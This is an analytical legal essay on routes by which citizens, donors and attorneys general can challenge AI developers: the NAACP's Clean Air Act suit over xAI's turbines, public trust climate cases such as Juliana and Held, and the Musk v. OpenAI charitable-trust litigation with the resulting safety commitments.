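The NAACP answered in July that the text of the Clean Air Act authorises private enforcement and that no court had ever accepted the government's theory. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026) reports that the NAACP responded to *Polansky* by arguing that the False Claims Act has materially different wording. The False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss a whistleblower's case, and the Clean Air Act has no such provision.

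The motion also had a technical flaw, because the Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator, not the Justice Department. The EPA had told reporters in June that it was not a party, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. Three weeks later the department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to its motion (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

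The two sides also disagree about the EPA's view of the permits. According to Greenberg Traurig, the department argues that the EPA used its discretion to reject the NAACP's reading of the permit rules. Earthjustice says the EPA had ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

### What Judge Brown decided

Judge Debra Brown told the parties in an August phone conference that she intended to refuse the dismissal. The government treated this as a ruling and appealed on 18 September. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case, and Judge Brown later wrote that the appeal was premature because she had not yet ruled.

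The judge ruled on 19 October that the government could join the suit but not end it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gives the United States a right to dismiss a citizen suit unilaterally. She did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts" either. She reasoned that Congress wanted citizens to be able to sue when regulators decline to, and that it gave officials one way to prevent such suits, by starting and diligently pursuing their own case. She considered the government's national-security reasons irrelevant to the motion.

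The judge also discussed an amendment, which Congress rejected in 1990, that would have let the EPA's administrator take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. She took this as evidence, at most, that some members of Congress believed the administrator lacked that power. Her caution was sensible, because legislators reject amendments for many reasons.

Judge Brown had given the government until 23 October to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. That day, it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to award it legal costs, but not damages. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, notes that she had rejected the same argument four days earlier. The government may have wanted a formal ruling that it could appeal.

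On 30 October she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the plaintiffs had "statutory standing", that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that the citizen-suit provision does not violate Article II. She also rejected an argument that Congress had unlawfully delegated public power to private parties.

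Statutory standing is separate from injury under Article III. It concerns the cause of action, or whether the statute gives this plaintiff a right to sue. The Act lets a person sue "on his own behalf", so a defendant can argue that an association may not sue for its members. xAI seems to have argued along these lines, judging by MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). If the argument had succeeded, individual residents could still have sued in their own names, but they would have had to face a large company and the federal government on their own.

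Neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law, and the NAACP still has to prove its claims. The judge's view of "mobile sources" does remove one of the company's main defences. By late October she had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an immediate halt, and no injunction or further appeal seems to have followed by early December.

National security could matter more when she rules on that request, because a judge considering an injunction has to weigh the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar off California, even though the sonar might have harmed whales, because it gave great weight to the Navy's need to train. xAI is a private supplier and could presumably apply for permits, so its case is weaker than the Navy's. Stanley's declaration still gives the judge a reason to let the turbines run until the trial.

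The government also has a better chance on appeal than two defeats might suggest. Judge Jones's dissent in the ExxonMobil case, which eight judges supported, warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven other judges saw no Article II problem, but one of their reasons was that the government had supported that suit, whereas it opposes the NAACP's. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* points out that the effect could reach well beyond air pollution if the Fifth Circuit accepts the government's argument. An administration could then end citizen suits under other statutes, including any suits that Congress might create for AI, whenever they conflicted with its priorities.

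### Environmental review

Neighbours sometimes also sue under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute that Wagner used against the collider. A private data centre with state permits usually involves no major federal action, so the Act requires no impact statement. Even a federal air permit would not require one, because Congress has exempted the EPA's actions under the Clean Air Act. The statute matters more when a company builds on federal land, borrows federal money or needs a federal permit to fill a wetland. But in July 2025 President Trump told agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half the cost of a large data centre project is too little to make it a major federal action.

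A plaintiff who gets past that obstacle can win a better study but not a different decision. Since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), that study can be quite narrow. Opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that the agency that approved it should have studied the extra oil drilling it would encourage and the refining of that oil on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Five of them held that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing, and that judges should defer substantially to the agency's choices about what to include.

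An agency that reviews a power line for a data centre could therefore presumably leave out what a model trained there might do. A 1983 Supreme Court decision also suggests this. Residents near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania site of a partial nuclear meltdown, said the government should consider the psychological harm caused by their fear of another accident before it let the undamaged reactor restart. The Court held that the statute did not require this, because the harm came from a risk and not from a change in the physical environment.

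### What neighbours can change

If the NAACP wins everything it has asked for, xAI will have to switch off the turbines until it has permits, install better pollution controls and pay a fine. The shutdown would probably hurt xAI more than the fine. If the turbines supply a fraction *f* of a site's electricity and nothing replaces it, a training run that would have taken *T* days takes *T* / (1 − *f*) days. A 90-day run at a site that lost 40% of its power would take 150 days, a serious delay when competitors release new models every few months.

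But xAI could reduce the delay by buying electricity from the grid, bringing in cleaner generators or moving the work to another data centre. Neighbours can gain similar leverage through a citizen suit under the Clean Water Act if a site discharges polluted cooling water without a permit. Disputes about how much water a site draws mostly fall under state law.

A resident's motives do not affect her standing, so someone in Southaven who mainly fears advanced AI can still sue over the exhaust. But she would have to argue about nitrogen oxides, and her case would be the same if the computers across the state line were mining bitcoin. Officials deciding on an air permit consider the emissions and the equipment that controls them, and cannot refuse the permit on the grounds that the next version of Grok will be dangerous.

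## Suing government as trustee for the public: Held v. Montana and Juliana

The NAACP could sue xAI because Congress had passed a statute that allows such suits. The public trust doctrine does not need one. It treats the government as a trustee, someone who manages property for other people's benefit, and the public as the beneficiary. The beneficiary of a family trust can take the trustee to court for giving the property away, and in some states any resident can do much the same when officials neglect a lake or a shoreline. (Charitable trusts, which an attorney general normally enforces, are a separate body of law.)

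The public trust doctrine is attractive to someone who fears advanced AI because a beneficiary need not have suffered more than her neighbours. But the doctrine covers only certain resources, and its duties fall on governments.

### A harbour and a lake

In 1869 Illinois lawmakers gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including nearly all of Chicago's harbour. The state repealed the grant four years later and sued to establish its title. In *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the state held the lakebed, unlike land it owned for sale, in trust so that people could sail, trade and fish on the water above. The state could grant a private company a parcel for a wharf if that helped the public or did no substantial harm to the public's interest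 in the rest, but it could not hand over control of a whole harbour.

Justice George Shiras, dissenting, saw no reason why the power to grant a parcel should depend on its size, and thought the legislature should decide how large a grant was too large. His objection is fair because the doctrine lets judges overrule elected officials using a limit that is hard to define. The majority did not have to consider whether an ordinary resident could have sued, because the state had brought the case itself.

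Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wanted citizens to be able to use the public trust doctrine against their own governments. His 1970 article *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* argued that agencies tend to give in to a developer who wants part of a park, because the developer will lobby hard while a million people who each lose a little will do nothing. Judges only had to be sceptical when officials turned a resource open to everybody into one for a few, and could send the question back to the legislature for an open decision without running the parks themselves.

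Tim Such, a Berkeley student who had read the article, was the first to suggest using the doctrine to save Mono Lake, according to Mono Basin Research's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*. Los Angeles had been taking water since the 1940s from streams that feed this salty lake east of the Sierra Nevada, and the lake had shrunk by about a third. The National Audubon Society and a local group sued in 1979.

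The California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) extended the trust to those streams, which boats cannot use, because taking their water damaged a lake that boats can use. The judges also held that the trustee's duty continues after a permit is issued. California therefore had to reconsider rights it had granted to Los Angeles decades earlier, and to protect the lake "whenever feasible". Dunning (1983), in *The Mono Lake Decision*, saw this as a logical extension of what courts had already done with land. But the standard was vague, and Heydinger, in the environmental law journal *Environs*, found that lower courts and agencies had trouble applying it. It was 1994 before the state ordered Los Angeles to let the lake rise.

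The groups that sued did not have to own land by the lake. The court relied on its 1971 tidelands decision, *Marks v. Whitney*, under which any member of the public can claim harm to the trust. This rule makes sense when the government, as trustee, is the likely wrongdoer. If only the attorney general could enforce the trust, the office might have to sue the government it normally defends. Other states still require some personal injury or leave most of the enforcement to officials.

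It is doubtful that the federal government is a trustee for the public. In a 2012 dispute over Montana riverbeds, the Supreme Court remarked that the public trust doctrine is a matter of state law. The D.C. Circuit relied on that remark two years later when it rejected a climate suit by young people. So the doctrine is a poor tool for challenging a federal decision to clear an AI model.

### Juliana: a real injury and no remedy

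In 2015 twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon for promoting fossil fuels. An environmental group and the climate scientist James Hansen, acting as guardian for "future generations", joined them. The Oregon Encyclopedia credits the legal framework to Mary Wood, a law professor who argued that governments hold the atmosphere in trust. The plaintiffs also claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. The trial judge let both claims go forward.

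In the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), two of three judges ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case for lack of standing, but the plaintiffs got much further than Hunt. One had left her home on the Navajo Reservation because water was scarce, and another had fled floods several times. The majority accepted these as concrete injuries, said it did not matter that climate change affects everyone, and found enough evidence of causation to go to trial. The United States produced about 15% of the world's emissions, and federal leases and subsidies had increased those emissions. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 6% from American vehicles had been enough for the Supreme Court.

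The Juliana plaintiffs lost on redressability. The majority required that a court order be substantially likely to relieve their injuries and be within a judge's power to give. The plaintiffs had asked for an order that the government prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuels and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their own experts thought that only transforming the country's energy system would work. A judge would have had to decide whether each version of the plan was good enough and supervise it for decades. The majority thought these decisions belonged to Congress and the President.

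Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. She thought that even a partial and temporary reprieve would be worth having. Lifson and Bustos (2020) similarly argue that the majority's scepticism about partial relief conflicts with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where slowing the rise in emissions was enough. They have a good point about the first half of the test, whether relief would help, but the majority was only "skeptical" on that half and decided the case on the second, the limits of a judge's power.

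In reply to the dissent, the Juliana majority also wrote that the end of the Republic would not count as a personal injury because every citizen would feel it equally. A lawyer for an AI company would quote this against anyone suing over the risk of human extinction. But the remark was not necessary to the decision, and it fits poorly with the majority's own view that a widely shared injury can still be concrete. A person who would die in a catastrophe also has more at stake than the survival of the constitutional order.

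The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration that the government's energy policies were unconstitutional. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the case dismissed again. The Supreme Court refused to hear it on 24 March 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Juliana v. United States* (2025).

A plaintiff who asked a federal judge to make the government produce a plan for safe AI would face the same problem. Even if she proved that an AI system had injured her and that federal policy contributed, the judge would still have to decide how much testing, security and delay is enough.

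### Held: a right in the constitution's text

Montana's 1972 constitution gives "all persons" an inalienable right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requires the state "and each person" to maintain one for present and future generations. In March 2020, sixteen young people aged 2 to 18 sued the state over a law that limited what its agencies could consider before approving projects such as coal mines. The 2011 version barred agencies from considering effects beyond Montana's borders. Weeks before the trial in June 2023, legislators rewrote the law to exclude greenhouse gases altogether and added a clause to stop judges from blocking permits on that ground.

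The plaintiffs had also asked for a plan to cut emissions and for an expert to review it, much as in *Juliana*. The trial judge dismissed those requests before trial because she had no power to grant them, but she let the challenge to the law continue. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), six of the seven Montana Supreme Court justices upheld her ruling that both provisions were unconstitutional. They relied on the constitution's text rather than the older trust doctrine, although the duty they found resembles a trustee's.

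The dissenting justice objected that a million other Montanans could tell similar stories, and the state argued that nothing Montana did would noticeably change the climate. The majority avoided both objections by defining the injury as the violation of the constitutional right. Since every person holds that right, the majority reasoned, violating it can cause a concrete injury even if everyone is injured. Otherwise, nobody could challenge the government's most harmful and widespread acts. A court can also fully remedy such an injury by striking down the law, even if doing so doesn't affect the temperature. The majority rejected the state's argument that other polluters' emissions excused its own conduct.

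At trial the plaintiffs described smoke that kept them indoors, drought on their families' ranches and the loss of glaciers. The court said these harms would also have been enough for standing, but it did not need them. That may matter to people whose main harm is fear. The state had asked for psychiatric examinations of eight of the plaintiffs, covering their drug use and school performance, and the courts refused because the case did not depend on their mental health.

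The Held plaintiffs won a narrow victory that canceled no permits. According to the Montana Supreme Court's synopsis (2024), agencies may now consider greenhouse gases, but judges will decide in later permit cases whether a particular project needs an analysis of them.

### The same plaintiffs in federal court

Eva Lighthiser, one of the winning plaintiffs in *Held*, and 21 other young people then sued President Trump over three executive orders that promote fossil fuels. At least seven of the *Held* plaintiffs took part. They made no public trust claim and relied instead on their rights to life and liberty and on limits to the President's power, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). A federal judge in Montana heard two days of testimony and dismissed the case in October 2025, "reluctantly" according to *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging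 Trump Executive Orders* (Drew, 2026).

In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a youth-led challenge to Trump's energy orders in June without deciding whether the plaintiffs were injured. The judges thought agencies might have taken the same steps without the orders, or might take them under other laws if a court blocked the orders. They also objected that a judge would have to examine "an untold number" of government actions to see which ones carried out the orders. Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders* that in August no judge on the court asked for a rehearing.

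| | *Juliana* | *Held* | *Lighthiser v. Trump* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal | State | Federal |
| Legal basis | Implied right to a liveable climate, and the public trust | Written right to a clean and healthful environment | Rights to life and liberty, and limits on the President's power |
| What a judge would have to do | Supervise a national energy plan | Strike down two provisions | Block everything that carries out three orders |
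| Personal harm | Real | Proved at trial, though not needed | Not decided |
| Result | No standing | Plaintiffs won | No standing |

The text of Montana's constitution seems to have mattered most to the different results in Held and Juliana, since it allowed the court to treat the violation itself as the injury. The narrow remedy in Held also helped, but the two effects are hard to separate because no federal court has yet ruled on a narrow version of the claim. Evidence of personal harm cannot explain the difference, because some of the same people won in one court and lost in the other.

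A new case may soon test whether seeking a narrow remedy helps plaintiffs establish standing. On 16 November 2026, Lighthiser and 20 others, aged 1 to 27, asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule on carbon emissions from power plants. They deliberately challenged one agency over one action (Drugmand 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*). Their lawyers say the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California's energy use produces. If the judges still find no standing, the choice of court will look much more important than a narrow remedy. The plaintiffs also needed an existing rule whose repeal they could challenge, and federal agencies have no comparable rule on training AI models.

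### Hunt's trust claim and the Nāwahine settlement

Hawaii's constitution requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to conserve the islands' natural beauty and natural resources, including land, water, air, minerals and energy sources. Hunt relied on this provision in his suit against OpenAI, although he described it in his complaint as a duty of the state and its agencies. He argued that the state was involved in deploying unsafe systems because government bodies throughout Hawaii use OpenAI's products. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii pointed out that he had not sued any of those bodies, and permanently dismissed the claim.

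The judge had found that she had no jurisdiction, so a state court might give her remarks on this claim little weight. But she was probably right. Hunt had not sued the state, and most of the harms he described were to jobs, culture and elections, which are not natural resources. He would have had a stronger claim against a state that had let a data centre drain an aquifer.

Article XI, section 9 of the same constitution was closer to what Hunt needed. It lets any person enforce the right to a clean and healthful environment against "any party, public or private", so the objection that OpenAI is a company would not have applied. But laws on environmental quality define the limits of the right, and Hawaii's laws on pollution and conservation do not cover chatbots.

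A state, as trustee, can also invoke the trust against private companies. Hawaii's suit against oil companies, which the federal government failed to block, includes a claim for harm to "public trust resources", according to Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration’s Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit*. A state could presumably bring a similar claim against an AI company that polluted a river, though not for training a dangerous model.

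Hunt also relied on a settlement. In 2022 thirteen young people, with Navahine as lead plaintiff, sued Hawaii's Department of Transportation. They argued that the department was violating the public trust and their right to a healthy environment by building highways instead of cutting emissions. The parties settled in June 2024, days before the trial. The department agreed to plan for zero emissions from ground transport and inter-island sea and air travel by 2045. It also promised to spend at least $40 million on public chargers for electric vehicles by 2030 and to set up a youth council. The court can oversee the agreement until 2045.

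This is similar to the plan that the judges in *Juliana* said they could not supervise. A state government can accept supervision that a federal court would not impose, and here the department had agreed to the goals.

According to MLex's summary, Hunt's July 2025 brief called the agreement a landmark and argued that Hawaii courts had already created "the exact legal framework needed" to deal with OpenAI. That overstates the agreement, since a settlement binds only the people who sign it and sets no precedent. The defendant was also a state department, and the subject was carbon dioxide, which already has a well-documented effect on Hawaii's air and coastline. The agreement does show that a case that gets close to trial can produce concessions that no judge would have ordered.

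### Could data or computing power be held in trust?

Several writers have proposed that governments hold more things in trust for the public. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Public Trust in Data* (2021) that states and cities should own and manage their residents' personal and location data as trustees. Companies gain from collecting these data, while society as a whole loses privacy and becomes more unequal. As with the harbour, the trustee could allow uses that benefited the public broadly but not ones that benefited a handful of firms. Huq wanted governments to create these trusts and did not assume that judges would find them in existing law.

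Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth focus more on knowledge in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023). They argue that AI companies train their models on material the public created and put online, and may then degrade it, for example by filling the internet with machine-written text. They propose that companies disclose more about their data, pay for monitoring and contribute good data. They do not rely on the public trust doctrine, but their argument is similar to Sax's because many people lose a little while a few companies gain a lot.

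Most proposals for computing power involve public ownership. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others. Someone might go further and argue that a few companies' control of the most powerful computers is like the railroad's control of Chicago's harbour.

The comparison fails on ownership. Illinois had held the lakebed since it became a state, so the railroad could receive only what a trustee was able to give. No government has ever owned the chips in a private data centre, and one that claimed them now would probably have to pay for them. Since the trial in *Held*, Montana has even limited its own power over private computing. Its 2025 Right to Compute Act requires the state to have a compelling reason for restricting the lawful private use of computing resources.

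Data are also difficult because copying does not use them up. Los Angeles left less water in Mono Lake, but a company that trains a model on an encyclopedia leaves the encyclopedia intact. The public trust idea fits better when a government gives one company exclusive access to data, such as the medical records of a state's public hospitals. The public then loses something, as the people of Chicago would have if the railroad had kept their harbor.

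It is also unclear what a trustee of data or knowledge would have to do. California's agencies struggled to apply the "whenever feasible" standard even though the lake's level was easy to measure. Knowledge has no comparable measure, and people would disagree about whether a new model added to it or harmed it. Huq's version avoids some of this difficulty because a statute could list the permitted uses. But it would put a lot of personal information in the hands of the government, which some residents may trust less than a company.

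If all knowledge were trust property, anyone could challenge almost any public decision about research, schools or software, and judges would have no obvious way to limit the claims. *Held* suggests that universal standing can be manageable when the right is in the constitution's text and the target is a single law. California has let any member of the public raise trust claims since 1971, but only about certain waters, lands and wildlife. A trust in knowledge would have no such limit unless a legislature set one, and the trust would still not give anyone standing in federal court.

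A statute like the one Huq proposes could let a resident contest her state's contract to hand hospital records to an AI developer, but the developer could then train the same model on data from elsewhere.

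## A donor and two attorneys general: the dispute over OpenAI's mission

Charity law, unlike the public trust doctrine, binds private organisations. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Because a charity has to use its property for its stated purpose, a person with standing could ask a judge whether OpenAI is developing its models for that purpose. Elon Musk, one of its founders, brought such a case and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not sue to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but obtained written commitments about how the company makes safety decisions.

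### Why charities answer to an attorney general

A family trust has beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest trustee. When someone instead leaves money to relieve poverty or support research, no particular person is entitled to it, so nobody has an obvious right to sue. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for enforcing such gifts, and American states adopted the same rule. The rule also keeps charities such as hospitals from having to spend donations defending their decisions in court against anyone who dislikes them.

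The attorney general's office has to watch a great many charities and may have political reasons to leave a powerful one alone. The California Supreme Court allowed other plaintiffs in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), where a minority of the college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The court reasoned partly that trustees are few and have a duty to run the charity, so letting them sue creates little risk that the general public will harass charities with lawsuits.

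Courts in many states also hear lawsuits from people with a "special interest" in a charity. In 1990 a court in Washington, D.C., let poor elderly widows challenge plans to close and move the Edes Home, which a bequest had founded for widows like them in Georgetown. They belonged to a small group with a definite stake. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Because that mission covers everyone, an ordinary person would struggle to show a special interest.

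A relator is a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue in the state's name. The relator usually pays for the case, and the attorney general can still control or end it. This helps when officials think a complaint has merit but lack the staff to pursue it, though it doesn't help someone whose complaint the attorney general has rejected.

### The rules in California and Delaware

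Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a charitable corporation's breach of trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or a director
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back
- the attorney general, or a relator

Private plaintiffs other than relators must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. A serving director is probably the best placed on this list to challenge OpenAI's safety decisions, since she can see the evidence and sue without anyone's permission. If her colleagues voted her off the board, she could continue a suit she had already begun, as the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023).

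Delaware's rules matter because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The state's attorney general represents the public's interest in charities, and its courts have also recognised that people with a special interest in a charity can sue. But Delaware's corporation statute has no comparable list of who may sue, and in 2008 the state's supreme court held that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue on a company's behalf. That case involved an ordinary business, so the ruling may not apply to charities. In 1991 the same court held that directors of a charitable corporation are subject to the standards of corporate law, which give them more discretion than trust law would.

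### From nonprofit to company

*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) describes in detail how the charity came to control a business. Its founders wrote in 2015 that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to make it open source, and that "safety should be a first-class requirement". By 2017 they thought they would need far more money than donors could give. Musk suggested that Tesla, his car company, could finance the work, while his colleagues favoured a for-profit affiliate. He left the board in February 2018.

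In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2021, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. It owns about a quarter of the business, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). By the time of the trial the company was valued at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

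### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Musk sued in federal court in Oakland in August 2024. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, which joined him as a plaintiff. On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar OpenAI from various business activities before trial, including its conversion into a for-profit entity (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). She wrote that whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough, and there was evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a business.

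The "toss-up" concerned the merits. A person asking for an order before trial has to show that he will probably win, and Musk had shown only that he might. The judge did accept that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, as Piedmont Exedra reported, and she offered an early trial on that claim. Few of the plaintiffs in the other AI cases have persuaded a judge that the harm they feared would be irreparable. Musk had an advantage because OpenAI had announced the conversion, so the judge did not have to guess whether it would happen.

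### Can a donor sue?

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial on the four claims against it that were ready to be tried. It first argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. The argument had good support in the older law. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law from 1959, expressly excluded the settlor, or creator of a trust, from those who could sue to enforce it. The third edition, published in 2012, includes the settlor, but OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted the change.

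Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this on 15 January 2026. She reasoned that California courts had made the second edition part of state law and now looked to the third for guidance, without adopting it phrase by phrase. She also relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor who had endowed a university chair in heart and chest surgery complained that the university failed to appoint someone qualified. A California appeals court let the donor sue even though the attorney general could have done so. The judge concluded that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest, because he had kept the right to advise on his gifts and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

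OpenAI's other argument was that Musk had not given it the money directly. He had donated about $38 million, made up of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. Some went through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund's manager which charity should receive it. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any interest that could give him standing under Article III.

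OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor lost a suit over the fees his fund charged. The judge thought that case quite different, because Pinkert had sued the fund and nobody had stopped him from advising it about his donations. Musk was suing the charity that eventually received the money, and he had used his right to advise to send it there. She added that the rule OpenAI argued for would leave a large number of charitable gifts with less protection, because so many donors now give through intermediaries.

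OpenAI also argued that section 5142 doesn't apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge held that it does, because OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters there, and allegedly broke its duties there.

The ruling on intermediaries seems sensible, since a charity's duty to respect a condition should not depend on which bank sent the money. The ruling on section 5142 is less secure. The statute does not mention donors, and the judge had to describe Musk's interest as "arguable" and "quasi-contractual" to bring it within its terms. She also did not go through the three parts of the federal standing test, and an appeals court must confirm standing even if no one raises the issue.

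The judge left for trial the question of whether a trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a separate trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had given the money on two terms, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. OpenAI said the money came with no conditions and gave him no control, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

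Neither term concerned safety. Open source would have meant publishing the technology, which many people who fear dangerous models oppose. A donor who wanted a say over training would have to write that into the gift. For example, she could give $5 million on the signed condition that the laboratory has outside experts test every new model before using it internally. Under the January order, she could probably sue if the laboratory skipped a test.

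### A verdict about dates

Musk dropped his fraud claims against OpenAI and its co-founders on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. He sought Sam Altman's removal from the board, an end to the for-profit structure and hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

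The charitable-trust claim had a three-year time limit, so Musk needed to show that he had neither known nor had reason to know of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the subsidiary it had announced in 2019, for which Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet in 2018. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that the full breach became clear only with Microsoft's investment in 2023. His public statement in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" probably hurt his case.

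On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" because, he said, it meant that Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit "technical". The jurors may have agreed with Savitt about Musk's motives, but they did not have to consider them to reach their finding.

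No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, what its terms were, or whether OpenAI broke them. The ruling that a donor like Musk has standing survived the verdict, but it came from a single trial judge, and other judges are free to disagree. Musk also has antitrust and other claims in a second phase of the case. In July 2026 he won an order that could lead to a decision on the antitrust claims (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

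Musk said in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, and Molo said the same. Press coverage does not seem to show that Musk had appealed by early December 2026. An appeal normally has to wait until the trial judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters judgment on some of them earlier.

The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the claims the jury considered. California also gives its attorney general ten years, not three, to sue over charitable property. If the breach happened in March 2019, as OpenAI's account of the dates suggests, the state has until 2029 to sue.

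### What the petitioners asked for

People without standing can still write to an attorney general. When OpenAI announced in late 2024 that it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups urged Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets. They had a precedent from the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company and had to put about $3 billion into new charitable foundations. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates sent an open letter to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, arguing that no price could compensate the public for losing a nonprofit's authority over AGI.

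On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The petitions may have influenced the officials, the company or both, though Musk's pending lawsuit and investors' interests make it hard to say how much.

The attorneys general had more leverage than the petitioners because OpenAI could not safely restructure while either attorney general might sue. On 27 October 2025 Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, agreeing not to object to the restructuring as long as the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete. Jennings published a statement of no objection with nearly the same commitments. Unlike the California agreement, which has a clause on disputes, the Delaware document is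 a statement by one official, so Jennings or a successor would presumably enforce it through the office's general authority over charities.

### The terms on safety

The most unusual commitment is that, on "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Because this rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders may also have ways to enforce it.

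Suppose OpenAI's security staff ask for two more months to test a model, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company could weigh the sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not. They could still release the model at once if they honestly believed that early access would help humanity, or that a careless competitor would otherwise get ahead. The rule excludes some reasons but does not require any particular decision, and an outsider would find it hard to prove which reasons the directors had. It also applies only to decisions that somebody has recognised as safety or security decisions, and OpenAI has not published its definition.

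The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a more concrete power to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

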